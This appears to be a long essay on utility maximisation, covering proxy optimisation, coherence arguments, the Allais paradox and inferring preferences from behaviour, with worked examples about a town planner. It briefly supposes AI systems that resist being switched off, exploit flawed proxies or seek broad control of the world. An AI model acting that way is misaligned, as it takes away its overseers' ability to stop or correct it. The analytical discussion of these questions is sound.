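Neth suggests a simpler remedy: maximise the best available proxy until true utility begins to fall, then look for a better proxy. On the path in the table, an agent that started at (3, 3) would stop at a true utility of 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. An agent that started at (2, 2) and also gave up beauty only when it had to would stop at 6 instead of continuing to 4.25.

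This requires someone to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not the whole function, but even that may be too hard to judge when there are many features. If a planner's decisions make 300 features slightly worse, the total loss could be large even if nobody notices any single change. Some losses also appear long after the decisions that cause them. In the department that counts publications, it may be years before anyone can tell that the work has become less significant.

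Neth adds that true utility may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, and stopping then might make things worse. True utility might also fall from the first step, so the method does not guarantee an improvement. The method also requires that someone be able to stop the agent, but a government may have legal reasons to continue a failing policy, and an AI system might resist being switched off.

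### Letting values steer the search

The essay *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* argues that an agent with imperfect values won't necessarily exploit their flaws, because values can guide the search for plans without grading every possible plan.

On this view, a person who values sweets has thousands of small dispositions, such as a tendency to reach for sweets when she sees them. If she lost one of them, she would still value sweets. Together they influence which plans she thinks of, and none of them produces a number for her to maximise.

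In one example, a child who cares about getting good evaluations from his mother has a reason to look for plans that fool her, so she would have to correctly judge every plan he could think of. A child who cares about working hard has no such reason. If he can predict that a way of thinking will trick him into laziness, he will avoid it because he wants to work hard.

The planning program sketched in the essay considers five changes to its current plan at a time and adopts one that looks better. Such a narrow search favors overrated plans less strongly than a wide one does. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of five is about 1.2 on average, compared with 11.5 for the largest of 2^100. But the agent also has fewer good plans to choose from, and after thousands of rounds it has had many more chances to adopt a plan because of an error.

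A commenter under the essay objects that mature agents turn their dispositions into explicit goals. Suppose the hard-working child moves to a tropical island, where he studies alone and his grandmother never disciplines him. Habits that depended on his classroom no longer help, so to keep working hard he has to make hard work a conscious goal and plan for it. The commenter expects a sufficiently advanced agent to do this with all its values, combine them into one utility function and maximise it. Errors in the function would then matter again.

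Another commenter replies that the child's existing dispositions lead him to adopt the goal and continue to control how he pursues it. The commenter also doubts that many children who value kindness and friendship abandon those values when they become reflective adults. That is some evidence about people, who can consider only a small number of plans, but weaker evidence about an agent that can search far more widely.

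The essay predicts that such an agent will foresee the danger and limit its own search. This might prevent errors about the things it values, but it would not protect features it doesn't value at all. An agent that wants only diamonds, and never fools itself about how many it will get, still has a reason to close the library if the money saved would buy more diamonds.

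## What an observer can predict from a high-dimensional utility function

An observer who knows that an agent wants only diamonds can predict that it will close a library if the savings would buy more diamonds. The observer can predict much less from knowing only that the agent maximises some utility function. Maximisation rules out inconsistent choices, and choices can be inconsistent only if the same outcomes come up more than once. Outcomes repeat less often when the utility function depends on more features.

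### Counting what maximisation rules out

Suppose the town planner chooses between towns A and B, then B and C, then C and A, and each choice reveals a strict preference. Her choices can form eight patterns. Two of these are circular (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse). No utility function fits a circular pattern, because A's utility would have to be higher than itself. Each of the other six patterns fits a ranking of the three towns.

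Now suppose she makes ten choices between pairs of towns, and no town appears in more than one pair. There are 1,024 possible patterns of choices, and every one fits some utility function, because the function only has to give each town she chose a higher number than the one she rejected. If the ten choices were instead all the pairs from five towns, only 120 of the 1,024 patterns would fit a utility function, one for each ranking of the five.

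| Choices | Possible patterns | Patterns that fit a utility function |
|---|---|---|
| All 3 pairs from 3 outcomes | 8 | 6 |
| All 10 pairs from 5 outcomes | 1,024 | 120 |
| All 28 pairs from 8 outcomes | 268,435,456 | 40,320 |
| 10 separate pairs from 20 outcomes | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Choices can conflict only if the pairs on offer form a loop, as the three pairs from A, B and C do, or if the same pair comes up twice. With three yes-or-no features there are eight plans, and any eight choices must include a loop or a repeat. With ten features there are 1,024 plans, and a hundred choices between randomly drawn pairs have only about a 1 per cent chance of including either. With forty features, an observer would almost certainly never see a choice that might have contradicted earlier ones, even after watching the planner for her whole career.

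### The Allais paradox

Expected utility theory seems to make firmer predictions when choices involve risk. The best-known test is a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the first, a person chooses between £1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, she chooses between an 11 per cent chance of £1 million and a 10 per cent chance of £5 million.

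Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of £5 million in the second. No utility function over money fits both. The first choice requires

0.11 × U(£1m) > 0.10 × U(£5m) + 0.01 × U(£0),

and the second requires the opposite.

The contradiction disappears if the person faces the two choices on different days and her utility function can depend on the day as well as the money. Suppose that on Monday she assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 10 to £1 million and 10.5 to £5 million. The certain million is then worth 10 and the gamble 9.95, so she maximises expected utility by taking the certain million. If on Tuesday she assigns £5 million a utility of 12 and the other utilities stay the same, the chance of £5 million is worth 1.2 and the chance of £1 million 1.1, so she maximises expected utility by taking the chance of £5 million.

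One extra feature is therefore enough to remove the conflict, if it differs between the choices and utility can depend on it arbitrarily. Even a utility function over money alone rules out little if no amount appears twice, since someone could assign unrelated utilities to £1, £1.01 and £1.02. She may still be making mistakes by her own standards, but an observer who allows every such function can't detect them.

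### A utility function for any behaviour

Taken to its limit, this freedom yields a utility function for any behaviour whatever. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1, the maximum, at every step. But if its usual behaviour ends with switching itself off, it might score more by departing from that behaviour once and then collecting points for longer. To prevent this, the function must give 0 at every step after the first departure.

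Coherence arguments hold that an agent does best to give consistent numerical values to whatever it cares about and maximise the expected total. Some people had inferred from this that a highly intelligent AI system must pursue goals. According to *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, the researcher Rohin Shah replied that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some function, even the behaviour of a creature that only twitches. Others had made the same observation before him. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, AI Impacts accepts his conclusion that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour.

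The same construction applies to a rock, which perfectly maximises a function that rewards it for staying where it is. We can't use this function to predict what the rock will do, because we have to know what it will do before we can write the function down. Although describing an agent this way adds nothing to what an observer knows about it, the description can still be convenient for proving theorems about all kinds of agents.

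### When available actions make a difference

An observer can recover predictions by considering only some utility functions, as economists do when they assume that people prefer more money to less. Which restrictions help depends on what the agent can do. Maximisation rules out some behaviour only if the agent's choice of action affects its expected utility under every function being considered. If one function makes the agent indifferent between all its options, anything it does is consistent with maximising that function.

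How well an observer can predict an agent's choices depends partly on the actions available to the agent. Suppose an agent judges a sum of money only by its denominator when written as a fraction in lowest terms, and prefers larger denominators. It then ranks $5/9 above $3/4 and finds $1/9 exactly as good as $5/9. If it holds a whole number of dollars and every price is in whole dollars, nothing it buys will change the denominator, so an observer can't predict its purchases. But suppose it holds $3/4 and can multiply this by either 1/5 or 4/3. Its utility function is just as jagged, but its actions now change the denominator. The results are $3/20 and $1, and every utility function that increases with the denominator favours $3/20, so an observer can predict the choice.

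The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If some of the functions favour parks and others oppose them, the decision about building a park matters under every function, but the observer can't predict whether the park will be built.

An observer can sometimes make a prediction that holds for most utility functions in a class. Suppose one option commits the planner to a single plan for twenty yes-or-no features, while another lets her choose later among the other 1,048,575 plans. If her utilities for the plans are independent draws from the same distribution, the second option contains her best plan in all but about one case in a million. Adding features strengthens this prediction, but it is weaker if the planner is bounded. If she can examine only ten of the remaining plans, the best of those ten beats the single plan ten times out of eleven. The prediction also depends on treating her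 utilities as random draws, and it does not hold for an agent that wants only to twitch.

### Probabilities, states and short descriptions

The claim that utility maximisation has no predictive content is most plausible when choices involve no risk, because the axioms of expected utility then require little more than that preferences not be cyclic. When choices do involve risk, the axioms require more, provided the observer knows the probabilities the agent assigns to outcomes. Suppose a planner finds a middling plan exactly as good as a gamble with a 75% chance of her best plan and a 25% chance of her worst. She must then prefer the middling plan to a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst.

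But this works only if the observer knows which outcomes the agent treats as the same. In the Allais example, getting nothing may feel worse to someone who has just turned down a certain million. Suppose she gives £1 million a utility of 10, £5 million 12, and nothing 0, or −20 if she refused a certain million. The first gamble is then worth 9.9, less than 10, so she takes the certain million, and in the second choice she prefers the chance of £5 million. Her choices are consistent even if she makes both on the same day and the observer knows all the probabilities.

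Another reply restricts utility to states of the environment. Suppose the planner pays a penny to swap town A for town B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. If she prefers more money to less, and her utility depends only on her money and which town she has, she has made a mistake. If her utility can also depend on the time, she may have wanted each town when she bought it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* proposes a related restriction, which attaches rewards to states defined by the observable consequences of the agent's interaction with its environment instead of to arbitrary labels in a model. An agent then couldn't earn a reward for a twitch that made no difference to anything it might later observe.

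The axioms don't require this restriction, so anyone who relies on it needs a separate reason to think that the agent cares only about states. Many people also care about how a state came about, for example whether the planner kept her promises in building the park. And a complete description of a state may include records of everything the agent did, so a utility function over states could still depend on history. The restriction therefore helps most when states are described too coarsely to include such records.

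A third reply is to prefer short descriptions. Suppose an agent answers a thousand yes-or-no questions, and a goal that can be stated in 100 bits accounts for every answer. At most 2^100 goals have descriptions of that length, while there are 2^1000 possible sets of answers. If the agent had answered at random, the chance that any of those goals would fit would be at most one in 2^900. A utility function that rewards the agent for each answer it gave would always fit, but stating it would typically take about as many bits as listing the answers.

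*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* draws a similar distinction between maximising some utility function, which it accepts every object in the universe does, and being worth modelling as a maximiser. It argues that if an observer has good reason to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to that observer. Unlike the claim that an object maximises some utility function, the claim that it is worth modelling this way can be false. A short description isn't enough to distinguish a goal from a habit, though, because "twitch at every opportunity" is also very short.

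### What counts as the same outcome for a bounded agent

An agent's own view of its choices can also help an observer rule out some explanations of them. In its essay on goal-directed behaviour, AI Impacts argues that coherence depends on how an agent's behaviour fits its actual preferences and beliefs, so it isn't enough that an outsider can rationalise the behaviour. We could ask the person in the Allais example whether she cares which day it is. If she says no, and we believe her, we can reject the explanation that relied on the day. If an agent can't answer, or we don't trust its answers, we would have to decide which of its internal states count as preferences.

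A bounded agent's coarse view of the world is a further reason to expect outcomes to repeat. Aronowitz (2024), in *locating values in the space of possibilities*, gives a central place to the state space, which divides the world and an agent's actions into coarse-grained states and options. A planner who considers only five of twenty binary features has 32 outcomes in her state space instead of more than a million. Any 32 choices between pairs of these outcomes must include a loop or a repeated pair, so her behaviour could contradict the claim that she maximises a function of those five features, which makes that claim easier to test than one about all twenty.

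The observer has to know which five features she uses. There are 15,504 possible sets of five, so an observer who can pick a set after seeing her choices is more likely to find one that fits. His predictions will also be wrong if she attends to different features on different occasions, as the agents in Gabaix's model do when their circumstances become more or less variable.

Memory limits restrict an agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't maximise anything. By the earlier counting argument, a deterministic machine with a million bits of memory that faces a fixed series of ten million yes-or-no questions can produce at most one in 2^9,000,000 of the possible sets of answers. Here, knowing that the machine is bounded rules out far more than knowing that it maximises some unspecified utility function. However, the observer may be unable in practice to work out which sets of answers remain.

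### Mistakes that look like preferences

Bounded agents make mistakes, and an agent that fails to maximise one function can behave exactly like one that succeeds in maximising another. Suppose an observer watches the planner work in many towns. Each town lacks the land or money for some amenities, and she always builds every amenity the town can have. This is perfect planning if she values each amenity separately. But if she has the values in her original table, she makes a mistake whenever a town could have all three amenities, because she would do better to leave out the night bus.

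Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They describe a person by a reward function and a planning method, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planning method produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such method ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function the person might have.

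| What the planner might value | How she might plan | Would it serve her to leave out the night bus? |
|---|---|---|
| Each amenity separately | Perfectly | No |
| The combinations in her original table | By ignoring interactions | Yes, if the town can have all three |
| Nothing | By habit | It makes no difference |
| Acting exactly as she does | Perfectly | No |
| Having as few amenities as possible | By choosing the worst option | Yes |

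An assistant that wants to help her needs to know which row is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible. Her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, so the assistant can't exclude that one.

Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the combined description length of a planning method and a reward function. Applying the method to the function gives the person's behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a short program can also turn the behaviour into any of several useless explanations, such as that she acts from habit and has no reward at all, or that she is rewarded for acting as she does, the construction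 that fitted the rock. The description lengths of these explanations are therefore within a small constant of the shortest possible.

The same goes for reversing an explanation. If a person is good at getting what she wants, her behaviour also fits someone who wants the opposite and fails just as reliably. Changing two signs turns one description into the other, so the two are almost equally simple. Both results assume a programming language that can express these steps briefly.

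Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than the useless ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would count against it. They don't prove this, but they argue that a reasonable account of a person has to include the exact size of each of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When researchers asked which choices in the Allais paradox were rational, participants gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even if the conjecture is false, an assistant can't use simplicity to determine whether the planner likes amenities or hates them.

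This problem about preferences remains even when prediction is perfect. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Abbeel and Ng's apprentice didn't need to know the expert's reward function because it only had to perform about as well as the expert. But an assistant meant to do better than the person it serves has to decide which of her actions are mistakes.

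The same ambiguity arises over how far ahead a person looks. If the planner builds bus depots, she may be preparing for the buses she values, or she may look no further than the next building and value depots for themselves. An assistant that accepts the second explanation might keep building depots without ever running a bus.

Giving the planner more time might help. If she then starts leaving out the night bus, the natural explanation is that including it was a mistake, though her tastes may instead have changed while she was thinking. Choosing the first explanation requires an assumption, such as that further thought brings people's choices closer to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and say that observation alone can't supply them. People routinely judge one another's aims and errors, and often agree, so they presumably share many such assumptions.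 Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of these, together with enough data, would let an assistant infer the rest.

### Whether capable agents need preferences about the whole world

An AI system that maximises a utility function won't necessarily try to control as much of the world as it can, because the function may concern the system's own actions or only a small part of the world. People often argue that a useful system won't let others exploit it, so it must maximise a utility function, and it will therefore seek as much control as it can. The last step of that argument doesn't follow.

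Suppose a trading program does whatever a pure profit maximiser would do, except that it makes no trade when the profit maximiser would break the law. The program maximises a function that gives 1 for acting this way and 0 for anything else. Chess programs are a real example of limited scope. They consider only legal moves and have no preferences about anything away from the board, yet they easily beat the best human players.

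One response is that training will tend to produce agents that care about outcomes, partly because outcomes can be easier to measure than conduct. A developer can measure a trading program's profit every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Training that rewards later results also penalises an agent that spends resources only to return to where it started, so it may remove preferences for particular histories. This is a serious reason to expect goal-directed systems, but it depends on facts about training that don't follow from the axioms of expected utility. An observer who knows how developers trained a system may be able to predict a good deal about it, but most of that knowledge would be just as useful without the concept of utility.

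Developers might train an unrestricted system first, then train a second to imitate it except where it breaks a rule. This would take roughly two training runs instead of one, which might be acceptable. But the developers would have to build and control the unrestricted system before they could replace it.

### Prediction and steering come apart

Suppose the planner makes ten choices, each between two towns, and all twenty towns are different. Builders carry out each choice, which a coin flip would otherwise have settled. She exerts ten bits of control over which towns exist. Yet the claim that she maximises some utility function doesn't rule out any of the 1,024 combinations of choices she could have made.

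If a researcher asks her to compare all 28 pairs from her original eight plans, in a survey that nobody will act on, the same claim leaves only about one in 6,700 of her possible sets of answers. The researcher can start to predict the rest of her answers after the first few comparisons.
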